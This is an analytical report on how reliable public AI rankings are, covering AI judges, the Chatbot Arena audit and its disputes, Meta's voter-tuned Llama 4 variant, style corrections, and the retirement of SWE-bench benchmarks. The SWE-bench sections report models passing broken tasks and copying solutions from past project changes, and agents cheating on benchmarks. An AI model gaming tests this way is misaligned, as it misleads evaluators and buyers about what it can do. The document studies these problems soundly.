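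On average, the judges' scores on the five criteria left about 55% of the variance in their verdicts unexplained, ranging from 26% for GPT-4o-mini to 90% for one setting of DeepSeek-R1-32B. The judges also barely distinguished the criteria from each other, with most correlations above 0.93. Converting the verdicts into Elo-style ratings hid both problems, because the five scores then explained almost 100% of the variance.

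Feuer and colleagues conclude that such rankings can be largely noise, but their evidence doesn't go that far. A judge may be responding to something useful that isn't on the list of criteria, or may weigh the criteria differently for different questions. When the team had judges score each criterion separately, the scores changed a lot but the order of the models didn't. The experiment shows that the judges don't follow their instructions closely, but not that near-tied models swap places or that a bad model wins. The judges it used are also old now.

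*Rerunning the same judge* does sometimes swap two models' ranks. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that 13.6% of verdicts changed on average when the same judge answered again, or about 14 on a 100-question benchmark. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel, but if they are independent and equally likely to go either way, a three-point gap between two models would reverse in about 28% of reruns and a ten-point gap in about 3%. Averaging repeated verdicts helps, although the least stable 28% of questions needed 15 or more verdicts each. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) found that even the same request to the same model name can give different results. On a server they ran themselves, heavy traffic raised disagreement more than eightfold.

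*Changing the judge* can matter much more. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared ten newer reasoning models as judges and considered them broadly trustworthy in aggregate. Yet switching judges changed the leniency of verdicts by up to 56.1 percentage points. A judge that is equally lenient to every model doesn't change the ranking, much as pickier human voters didn't on Chatbot Arena, but it can completely change how many models pass a fixed standard.

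Asking more questions doesn't remove error that comes from the judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI judges assess 141 answers from a safety benchmark and found that differences involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average result. On this task and a political one, the usual standard errors should have been two to three times as large. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions, instead of one of each, halved the error but cost nine times as much.

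AI judges also disagree with people by more than random noise would suggest. Many AI-judged benchmarks save money by comparing every model with a single reference model. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) lists results for twelve such models. The rankings based on them put 95–98% of model pairs in the same order as a full set of AI-judged comparisons, but only 71–77% in the same order as Chatbot Arena's human voters. The roughly one-quarter of pairs ordered differently could easily include models that are far apart, though the figures don't show whether the people or the AI judge were right.

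## Audits of live leaderboards

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examines what happened on a live site, Chatbot Arena, rather than what could happen to a ranking if votes were changed in a copy of an arena's records. It pools about 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 public models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and the team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than proprietary rivals. Both the researchers and the site's organisers therefore have a stake in the answer. The organisers rejected many of the findings, but the two sides agree on more of the numbers than their tone suggests.

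### Which models the site tested, showed and removed

To identify unreleased models, the researchers collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main ranking, and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 including the separate ranking for questions about images. Models' answers about their own origins aren't fully reliable. Some entries called themselves ChatGPT, but the researchers concluded that they belonged to the site's own experiments.

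The site also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI each appeared in about 34% of the sampled battles, while no model from Allen AI, a non-profit laboratory, exceeded about 3.4%. These peaks come from small samples (OpenAI's is 34 of 100 battles on 28 February 2025), and a developer with many models has more chances of an unusually high day.

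Shares of all the data are a better guide. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% and Google 19.2%. The 83 models that anyone can download under restrictive licences received 29.7%, and the 41 with permissive licences received 8.9%. If the other 119 public models are proprietary, the average proprietary model got about 1.7 times as much data as the average open one. The organisers, then called LMArena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. The two open categories in the revised audit add up to 38.6%, which is close to the organisers' figure and mostly settles that dispute.

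A model's rating depends on how often it wins and against whom, so appearing more often doesn't in itself raise the rating. More appearances do narrow the margin of error and give the developer more examples of what users ask. Testing more variants also lets a developer collect more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of the site's prompts it could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

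The researchers call 205 of the 243 models "silently deprecated", meaning that they averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. The official list of retired models contains 47. About 88% of open models with restrictive licences and 89% of those with permissive ones had been deprecated, officially or silently, compared with 80% of proprietary models.

A site that keeps adding models has to drop some, but the ratings of dropped models go stale when users' questions change. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a retired model that was good at Russian keeps a rating it earned mostly in English. The researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task, and found that retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. But they chose extreme win rates, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first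 task and 20% of the time on the second. The simulation shows that retirements can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much they distorted this one.

### How much private testing adds

The sharpest disagreement is over how many points a developer gains by testing variants privately and releasing the best. The audit first estimated a gain of about 100 points from releasing the best of ten variants. LMArena objected that this figure came from drawing numbers from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread, and that its own simulation gave about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The revised audit simulates battles using LMArena's rating method and finds a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box still gives the old figure.

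Much of the gap arises because the two sides measure different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out the organisers' objections, separates luck from real differences between variants. The two sides' estimates of the effect of luck are close. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and the audit's formula gives a bias of 17.7 points for the best of 50 identical variants. The formula is an approximation that overestimates the bias, which averages about 14 points.

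If the variants' true ratings differ with a standard deviation of 20 points, as in an example from the audit's appendix, the highest-scoring of 50 variants will score about 47 points above the average. About 43 of those points reflect a preference that voters will continue to show, and the other 4 are luck.

The organisers consider the 43 points acceptable because they think benchmarks should help developers find their best model. This defence holds if voters prefer the most useful variants. But if the variants are equally useful and differ mainly in how well they please voters, the 43 points are the result of gaming, and no number of new votes will remove them. Neither simulation shows which is true, because both treat a variant's arena rating as its quality.

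The researchers also ran private tests on the live site. They entered the same small model twice under different codenames, and the two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so identical models should differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. LMArena was right to call this ordinary statistical noise. If anything, the result mildly supports LMArena's published margins. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other.

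LMArena denied favouring large developers. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that anyone could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It promised that a future policy would explicitly allow all developers to test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy was unclear on this.

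In their reply, the organisers stressed that they published a score only for the model a company released. The software developer Simon Willison thought this missed the main point. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) objected that a company could test dozens of models and release the one that scored highest, while the other scores stayed hidden. He wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants tested and all their scores. Readers could then correct for luck and see whether a company's variants all scored well or one had stood out.

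### What the 112% gain measures

The audit's most quoted figure is a gain of up to 112% from access to arena data. The researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with 7 billion parameters, changing only the share of the training mixture that came from arena battles. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena. An AI judge picked the winners.

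| Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The 112% is the relative rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Under the arena's formula, that change would be worth about 200 rating points, a very large gain, but nobody entered these models in the arena. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has no human votes and said the result therefore supported no claim about the live ranking. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the audit reports a correlation of 98.6% between ArenaHard and human preference rankings from the arena, so training that helps on one would probably help somewhat on the other.

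A bigger problem is that the experiment compares having a lot of arena data with having none. Most large developers had some, and Chatbot Arena published part of its data. The advantage that could distort a ranking is Google's over a small laboratory that uses the public data, and it is probably much smaller than 200 points.

The researchers interpret the flat scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, as a sign that the models had learned only the arena's peculiarities. MMLU can't establish this because it tests factual knowledge, and a model that had become much better at answering everyday questions might well score no higher on it. To separate useful learning from overfitting, the researchers would have needed fresh requests from people who don't use the arena.

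Arena prompts repeat. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates from 197,217 single-question conversations from November 2024 to April 2025 eliminated about 20% of them. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer with one month's data can therefore see part of the next month's test in advance, so new questions from users don't fully protect an arena from contamination.

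### A model tuned to voters' taste

In its April 2025 launch announcement for the Llama 4 models, quoted by Willison, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on the arena. That put it in second place, but Meta had released a different version for public download. In a statement reproduced by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. The site published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it was 32nd on 12 April, as The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

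Meta hadn't clearly broken a rule. Heise online noted in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* that the arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But readers were not told that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download.

Luck can't explain a difference this large, because picking the best of 27 variants adds only about 10 points when each rating has a standard error of 5. The drop of 30 places may overstate the difference in quality, since many models on the ranking had nearly equal scores. This is still the clearest real case of a developer moving a model a long way up a leaderboard by tuning it for votes. It doesn't show that the tuned version was worse for users, who may even have found it more pleasant to talk to. But anyone who chose Maverick because of its score was misled, because they got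 the standard version.

### The rules in late 2026

Arena has since closed the gap that Meta used. As of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The developer must also publicly promise to make the model available within two weeks, and then keep it available for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until the model can be retested.

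The rules on choosing the best of many variants have changed much less. The audit made five recommendations:

| The audit's recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | The developer sees the results privately, and Arena removes the variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No stated limit, "subject to our system's constraints" |
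| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

Arena now labels a model's score "preliminary" if people voted on it anonymously before its release, and keeps the label until enough new votes arrive. LMArena first proposed this only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every model tested this way but doesn't specify how many votes are enough. The label addresses luck, whose effect shrinks as votes come in, but not variants chosen or trained to please voters.

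Arena also handles unequal sampling better now. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that since July 2025 the site has given less weight to battles involving models that appear often. This widens margins of error, so more models tie. The reweighting can't update a retired model's rating, because that model gets no new votes.

Developers that test unreleased models still receive conversation data to help improve them, so the advantage that the 112% experiment tried to measure remains. The 30 April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) let a developer choose the standing instructions that its public model received during testing. The October text omits this permission, and readers can't tell from it whether the practice has stopped.

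### Correcting for length and formatting

If voters like long, neatly formatted answers, developers can gain points by producing them. The site's main defence is a statistical correction that LMSYS (2024) introduced in August 2024. It adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the log-odds of A beating B become

(strength of A − strength of B) + c₁ × (difference in length) + c₂ × (difference in formatting)

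Formatting here means separate counts of headings, bold phrases and list items. The computer estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together from all the votes. If model A leads model B by 40 points, and A's longer answers account for 30 of them, A's corrected lead is 10. Length was the dominant factor, and Arena described formatting as a second-order effect.

On the difficult prompts, the correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place with a version of ChatGPT and raised Llama-3.1-405B to third. Voters' preference for longer answers had therefore been strong enough to affect which company appeared to lead, and collecting more votes would not have corrected this.

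It is harder to say how much more informative the ranking became. The formula gives each model its own strength term, so it estimates the effect of length by comparing votes in which the same two models gave answers of different relative length. A longer answer may win because it is thorough or because it looks thorough, and the formula removes both advantages, so it can penalise a model for giving long, helpful answers. It also doesn't correct for features of style it doesn't measure. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone, after newer models on the site had become more expressive. Correcting for a confident manner or a habit of agreeing with the user would require further terms, and developers can find new ways to win votes through style faster than an operator can add terms for them.

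In August 2025 the site made the method without style correction the default for its search ranking, because style had different effects there. A rival arena run by Scale AI, a company that also sells AI training data and evaluations, corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

### Who votes, and how carefully

Surge AI gives the harshest assessment of arena voters. It reviewed 500 votes and reports disagreeing with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer stated that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Surge argues that unpaid volunteers reward confidence, length and formatting because they don't check facts. Surge sells evaluation by paid experts, so it benefits if people distrust free votes.

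The 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret without a chance rate to compare it with. If every vote had picked one of two answers by coin toss, reviewers who always picked a winner would have disagreed with about 50% of the votes. By that comparison, the votes contained no information about what Surge's reviewers value. But voters can also choose "tie" or "both are bad". If they picked among all four options at random, reviewers would disagree with 75% of the votes, well above 52%. Careful judges also disagree with each other, as the four students in Zhao and colleagues' experiment did.

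Purely random votes would give all the models about the same rating, so something consistent must make voters prefer some models to others. Surge's examples suggest that part of it is presentation. The length correction suggests the same, and it is better evidence because it draws on a large number of votes and comes from an organisation with an interest in defending them.

Arena's changelog contains other independent clues about voters, all from the site's own cleaning of its data:

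- In July 2025, limiting the most repeated prompts removed about 10% of votes. Prompts that tried to reveal a model's identity accounted for less than 4%.
- In September 2025 the site began removing votes from users whose voting patterns looked arbitrary. It didn't say how many there were.
- In May 2026 it reported that when it turned ordinary one-model chats into battles, voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company that had written the earlier part of the conversation. The site now corrects for both.

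The preference for the left-hand answer is noise, since an answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with its quality. If the site places models at random, this preference has the same effect as random votes.

The best evidence that publicity draws voters comes from the same changelog. In late August 2025 Google's image model "nano-banana" joined the site's rankings and brought in a wave of visitors who wanted pictures. Some of them asked for images in a part of the site that could only produce text, which made their votes useless for ranking. Arena had to filter those requests out of its ranking for questions about images and, a week later, out of its text ranking. The changelog gives no numbers, so the episode doesn't show whether the excited visitors who used the right page judged any worse than regulars. With the full records, Arena could check this by comparing votes on the same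 pairs of models before and during the rush, a method similar to the one Fang and colleagues used for newspaper advertisements.

Who votes also shapes what the ranking measures. The audit describes the arena's users as leaning towards software developers, and cites a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none mentioning Chaucer. Arena has responded by dividing the ranking. Its Expert ranking, launched in November 2025, uses only the 5.5% of prompts that Arena classifies as expert-level, and eight other rankings cover fields such as law and medicine. Buyers in those fields get rankings based on more relevant questions, but Arena selects only the prompts, not the voters, and someone who can ask a difficult legal question can't necessarily tell which answer is correct.

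### Betting on the ranking

Polymarket and Kalshi, two prediction markets, offer contracts that settle on Arena's ranking. A typical contract pays $1 if the named company is in first place on a certain date. Someone who buys 10,000 of them at 30 cents makes $7,000 if the company leads and loses $3,000 if it doesn't. These contracts reward people for predicting the score, but a large enough bet could also make it worthwhile to influence it.

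Manipulating a ranking may take few votes. Suppose a new model has 4,000 votes, wins half its battles against equal opponents and trails the leader by seven points. About 82 extra wins would close the gap. But if the model appears in 2% of battles, a person cheating alone would have to go through about 4,100 battles to cast those votes, recognising the model each time it appeared and avoiding the filter for unusual voting. A group or an automated system could do this more easily. The gap could also close by chance, since margins of error near the top are often larger than seven points. A sudden change of leader just before a contract settles is therefore not evidence of manipulation.

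### Checking a ranking against real work

The audits explain much of how the arena produces its ranking. They put an upper limit on some distortions, such as the dozen or so points that luck can add to the best of 50 variants. They also show that the ability to game the ranking is unequal, which matters because equal gaming would leave the order intact. But judging how informative the ranking is requires a measure of quality from outside the arena, which counts of votes, variants and retirements can't provide.

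Agreement between two rankings can overstate how informative they are. If two scores each equal quality plus their own independent noise, and are equally noisy, their correlation equals their informativeness. But suppose the two crowds also share a taste for something unrelated to quality. If quality and taste each have a variance of 1 and the independent noise has a variance of 0.1, the correlation is 0.95 but the informativeness is only 0.48. ArenaHard's 98.6% correlation with the arena has this weakness because its prompts come from the arena. A correlation with a second arena that has similar visitors would have it too.

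Static benchmarks don't depend on voters' tastes, but AI agents have scored highly on some of them by cheating instead of doing the tasks. Usage figures avoid both problems. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's suggestion to rank models by how much customers use them through OpenRouter, a service that makes switching between models easy. Many of those customers test models privately and bear the consequences of their mistakes. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been the most used model there over the past month, but it ranked about 20th in the arena. Voters may have undervalued it, or OpenRouter's customers may do different work from arena visitors. Price also affects usage, and Willison warns that one very large customer could distort the figures.

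A direct test would give models from different parts of the ranking tasks that no developer has seen, and have people who need the work done judge the results. The informativeness of the arena's ratings for those users would be the share of the variance in the ratings that the results explain. Repeating the test with a standard model and a version tuned for voters would settle the argument about private testing by showing whether tuning that gains points with voters also improves the work.

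## Whether serious users have left

Researchers have studied the flaws in public AI scores much more than how people use them. The evidence on use comes mainly from one small interview study, two surveys by investors, and the decisions of a few companies and leaderboard operators. In that evidence, people give scores less weight, or switch from one public score to another, much more often than they stop using public scores altogether.

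### Interviews with researchers

In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose language models. Three worked on natural language processing, the field that builds and studies such models. The study concludes that all eight distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as a rough guide. One called a ranking "a prior to somehow limit my search space".

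The study is better evidence that three people discounted leaderboards than that all eight did. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards, and someone who has never looked at a leaderboard can't discount or abandon it. The study's tally of the topics that came up records scepticism from six people but use of a leaderboard to narrow the options from only three, though others may have used rankings without mentioning it.

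Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and one estimated that 90% of model choices were made this way. They trusted peers most, then independent testers, then developers. Many stayed with a model once it was good enough.

All eight interviewees preferred arenas to static benchmarks. One didn't know what a score of 68% or 72% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, meant. However, the interviewer had shown everyone a visual comparison of the two, so those who had only just heard of leaderboards were giving a first impression rather than describing what they usually used.

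The NLP researchers had another reason to follow rankings, because reviewers of their papers expect comparisons with the leading models. The other participants did not feel this pressure.

Sadeghi and colleagues recruited through one department at the University of Waterloo and through referrals, and one researcher did all the interviews and analysis. The participants were students and postdoctoral researchers, so none of them was buying for a large company. Even if they had been a random sample, seven out of eight would fit a true share anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%.

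### How companies choose models

*How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 chief information officers, who run their companies' computing, for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Companies were increasingly using external benchmarks such as Arena as a first filter, then running their own trials and asking employees what they thought. These buyers were consulting public scores more, even though they discounted them. The survey closed on 8 May 2025, about a month after Meta's Llama 4 episode. The episode evidently hadn't driven them away, though some may not have heard of it. Andreessen Horowitz has a stake in the industry as an investor in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

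A second investor's survey, Sierra Ventures' *How Are CXOs Actually Using AI in 2026?*, covers more than 100 business leaders. Many of their companies were building their own tests, and the report calls generic benchmarks "meaningless" for specialised tasks. That complaint is about relevance, so it would apply even to a perfectly accurate ranking.

The boldest claim that users have left is the title of a TechRadar opinion piece, *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, by Henry Wang (2026), co-founder and chief operating officer of Kaon AI. The piece promotes in-house evaluation as a "competitive differentiator", and Wang may benefit if customers agree. It gives one executive's opinion and can't show how many builders have stopped using outside tests.

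Buyers have good reason to use a public score to narrow their options even if they don't fully trust it. Suppose a company is choosing among 20 models and the public score has an informativeness of 0.5. Assume also that quality and noise follow bell curves and that the company's own tests are always right. The table shows what share of the best model's advantage over an average model the company can expect to get.

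| How the company chooses | Models it tests | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the top scorer | 0 | 71% |
| Tests five models picked at random | 5 | 62% |
| Tests the five top scorers | 5 | About 95% |
| Tests every model | 20 | 100% |

A score that is half noise therefore saves three-quarters of the testing with little loss. The signalling calculation showed that a company that has already tested every model may not find the score worth reading, but few companies can test them all.

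Other changes could reduce the use of leaderboards even if the scores were accurate. One executive told Wang and colleagues that most models were now good enough for most tasks, so price mattered more. Buyers also rarely need a ranking if they seldom switch models. Another executive had tuned pages of instructions to OpenAI's models and would need a lot of engineering time to switch.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

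In the clearest case of abandonment, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on its own benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, on 23 February 2026. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (13 August 2024) had presented it as a more reliable version of an older test. Three engineers had independently checked each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

Slowing progress prompted the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the test. About 49 of the roughly 82 tasks that its reviewers found seriously flawed had tests that required details the task never mentioned. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. About 26 more tasks had tests that checked for features missing from the task description.

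Saturation, contamination and random noise all contributed to OpenAI's decision to drop the test. The flawed tasks left less than three points between the best score and the realistic maximum. With 500 tasks, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could easily hide any progress within that gap. Contamination best explains why the test was dropped instead of repaired, because OpenAI could have fixed or removed the flawed tasks but couldn't remove the answers from models that had already seen them. OpenAI's examples of models recalling answers prove exposure, but they don't establish how many points contamination had added.

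Passing the test also did not mean that a repair was good enough for a project to accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written repairs that passed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, notes that the systems had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. A buyer could correct for this by halving every score if maintainers rejected all models' work at the same rate, but if they rejected some models' work more often than others', the ranking would be wrong too.

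Other organisations kept using the benchmark. On its page *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" but still lists it, using 484 of the 500 tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.7 and disclosed in a footnote that its checks had flagged possible memorisation in SWE-bench Verified and two related tests. Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for not publishing its verdict on each task, which would have let others leave out the bad ones.

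### A replacement that lasted five months

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and others used it too. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, reports SWE-bench Pro results on its public dashboard. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the group first checked that it could reproduce OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of tasks that an automated filter had flagged. One, by AI agents with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and the other, by software engineers, found 249.

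These figures imply that models were passing tasks they should have failed. If the best model had passed only the 531 tasks outside the smaller list of 200 broken ones, it would have scored 72.6%. It scored 80.3%, so at least 56 of its passes were on broken tasks. About 30 of the 200 were broken mainly because their tests were weak enough for an incomplete repair to pass. That leaves at least 26 passes on tasks with other faults, such as missing or misleading instructions. The model may have guessed what the tests required or known the answers.

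The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings. The company had found some models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes instead of solving the tasks.

OpenAI had now lost confidence in two benchmarks, and this time it didn't recommend another public test. It still wanted public tests, because its decisions about releasing models and keeping them safe depend partly on them, so it asked others to build new ones with experienced programmers writing the tasks from scratch.

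### The end of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, started the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 to run the same tests on every model under the same conditions. More than 2 million people visited it in ten months, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. By mid-2024 some tests had become too easy, some had leaked into training data and some contained errors, so Hugging Face replaced all the tests and started a second version.

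For the first version, the team had also tested over 7,000 submitted models, many of which few people used. Even some near the top were experimental blends of other models, made in more than 20 successive steps. Publicity may have motivated some of these entries, but they didn't add noise the way careless voters do, because the team ran the same tests on every model. They mainly used up testing capacity and made the table harder to read. The second version highlighted models that the team and community had picked, and let users vote on which models to test next.

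The second version stopped accepting models on 13 March 2025, after scoring 4,576. Its creators said it had become obsolete because its six tests didn't measure newer skills in reasoning and in carrying out tasks as an agent, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). This problem is different from noise, contamination and saturation, because the tests could have measured the old skills perfectly and still become less useful as people began to care about new ones.

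In February 2025, shortly before the closure, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions because its software had marked correct maths answers wrong when their format was unexpected. tairc's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average score on the maths test rose by 4.66 points and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. The error probably doesn't explain the closure, since the team had already corrected it.

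There is also little sign that users had already left. When burtenshaw announced the retirement on Hugging Face's site, one developer complained bitterly about losing the only place to compare home-made models with everyone else's. The operator therefore closed the leaderboard while at least one person was relying on it, though one complaint isn't enough to tell how many people still used it.

The announcement directed readers to other public rankings, listing Chatbot Arena first. In February 2026 Hugging Face launched Community Evals, which lets benchmarks host their own leaderboards and automatically collects results from the models' pages (InfoQ, *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*, 2026). This spares Hugging Face the cost of testing thousands of models itself, but it may give developers more freedom to choose which results to publish.

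### What users turn to instead

Reiter considered newer benchmarks such as SWE-bench and Chatbot Arena better guides to real usefulness than multiple-choice tests, but probably easier to game because they are more complex. Moving to a more realistic test may therefore mean accepting more gaming. Good tests are also in limited supply. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful tests of the best models.

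An index that averages many benchmarks can be much harder to game than any one of them. In Frankel and Kartik's model with m = 3 and β = 1, a single benchmark has an informativeness of 0.10. If customers look only at the average of ten such benchmarks, and developers have to game each one separately, an extra point on one benchmark adds only a tenth of a point to the index. Developers then inflate each score a tenth as much, and informativeness rises to 0.92. But if one trick raises all ten scores at once, informativeness stays at 0.10.

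The operator of an index can also replace a failing test for all its readers, as Artificial Analysis did with SWE-bench Pro. However, a combination of tests may not measure a useful skill. Kearns applied a standard method for extracting underlying abilities from many scores to 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The dominant factor mostly reflected the models' size, which developers of open models usually publish anyway.

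**Usage rankings.** Developers can also game usage figures such as OpenRouter's, which came up in Willison's discussion of the arena. If a service keeps 5% of what customers pay, a developer that secretly buys $1 million of its own model's output gets $950,000 back, so the extra usage costs it $50,000 plus the computing. A temporary free offer can also inflate usage, without any deception.

Usage also responds slowly to quality, because companies that have built their systems around one model are reluctant to switch. If the ranking counts the amount of text processed, a wordy model will rank above a concise one that does the same work.

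Colleagues who have tried a model on similar work have evidence that public scores don't provide, but their opinions may not be independent. Suppose each of ten colleagues judges a model with an error variance of 1. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their opinions has an error variance of only 0.1. If half of each person's error variance comes from a leaderboard or social media post they have all seen, the average has an error variance of 0.55, which makes it less accurate than the average of two independent opinions. A researcher who has never opened a leaderboard may therefore still depend on one through colleagues' advice. Some of the researchers Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed got recommendations from social media, where developers also advertise.

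### Who left and who still has a reason to look

The withdrawals on record come from organisations that run or publish evaluations, while the buyers in the surveys mostly discount.

| Who | Public score | Response | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some computer science researchers | Leaderboards in general | Discounting | Suspicion of gaming |
| Large companies surveyed in 2025 | Arena and other benchmarks | Discounting | Need to try models on their own work |
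| Epoch AI | SWE-bench Verified | Discounting | Flaws in the benchmark |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Abandonment, with a public replacement | Contamination and flawed tasks |
| Artificial Analysis | SWE-bench Pro | Abandonment within a wider index | Copied solutions |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | SWE-bench Pro | Withdrawn recommendation | Flawed tasks |
| Hugging Face | Open LLM Leaderboard | Closure, later followed by other public leaderboards | Tests that didn't cover newer skills |

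The record probably misses some departures. OpenAI announces when it drops a benchmark, but a company that stops checking Arena has no reason to tell anyone. The surveys also cover different people at different times, so they can't show whether the same buyers have changed their habits. Visitor records that separate business users from casual ones, or repeated surveys of the same buyers, would be much better evidence.

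None of the withdrawals was a response to attention-driven voting. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis left static benchmarks, which don't involve voting, and Hugging Face closed a leaderboard that ranked models by test results. Arena's voting is often criticized, but the companies surveyed in 2025 were using it more. The evidence that casual participation is linked to serious users leaving is therefore weaker than the evidence that they drop tests with leaked answers or broken questions.

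Some people also have reasons to keep using a score they don't believe. An NLP researcher has to compare a new method with highly ranked models because reviewers expect it, even if nobody involved thinks the ranking is exact. A shared list gives a company's managers and engineers a common starting point. Wang and colleagues compare this use of benchmarks to the supplier ratings that companies consult when they buy software.

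Developers also use scores for publicity. Ganhotra reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 included a SWE-bench Pro result, with a note that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation.

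## Evidence on public safety indicators

A company that distrusts a coding benchmark can soon see which model works by trying them on its own code, but it can't test safety this way. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of 5,000 conversations has about a 95% chance of missing it.

Rare failures also make safety scores hard to compare. Suppose one model fails once in 1,000 requests and another once in 10,000. On a benchmark of 500 requests, both will get perfect marks about 58% of the time, though one fails ten times as often as the other. Test writers address this by choosing requests that are likely to cause failures, but then the score no longer measures how often the model fails in ordinary use.

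Usually nobody can check a safety score against real-world harm. Software maintainers can review an AI-written code fix and decide whether they would accept it, but the worst harms that safety tests are meant to prevent may never have happened. A year without a disaster could reflect safe models, good safeguards or luck.

Safety tests also give developers different incentives from leaderboards, where every extra point is worth something. A safety test often has a pass mark, and a developer that must pass before releasing a product gains a great deal from just passing and much less from scoring higher.

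### Safety benchmarks and general capability

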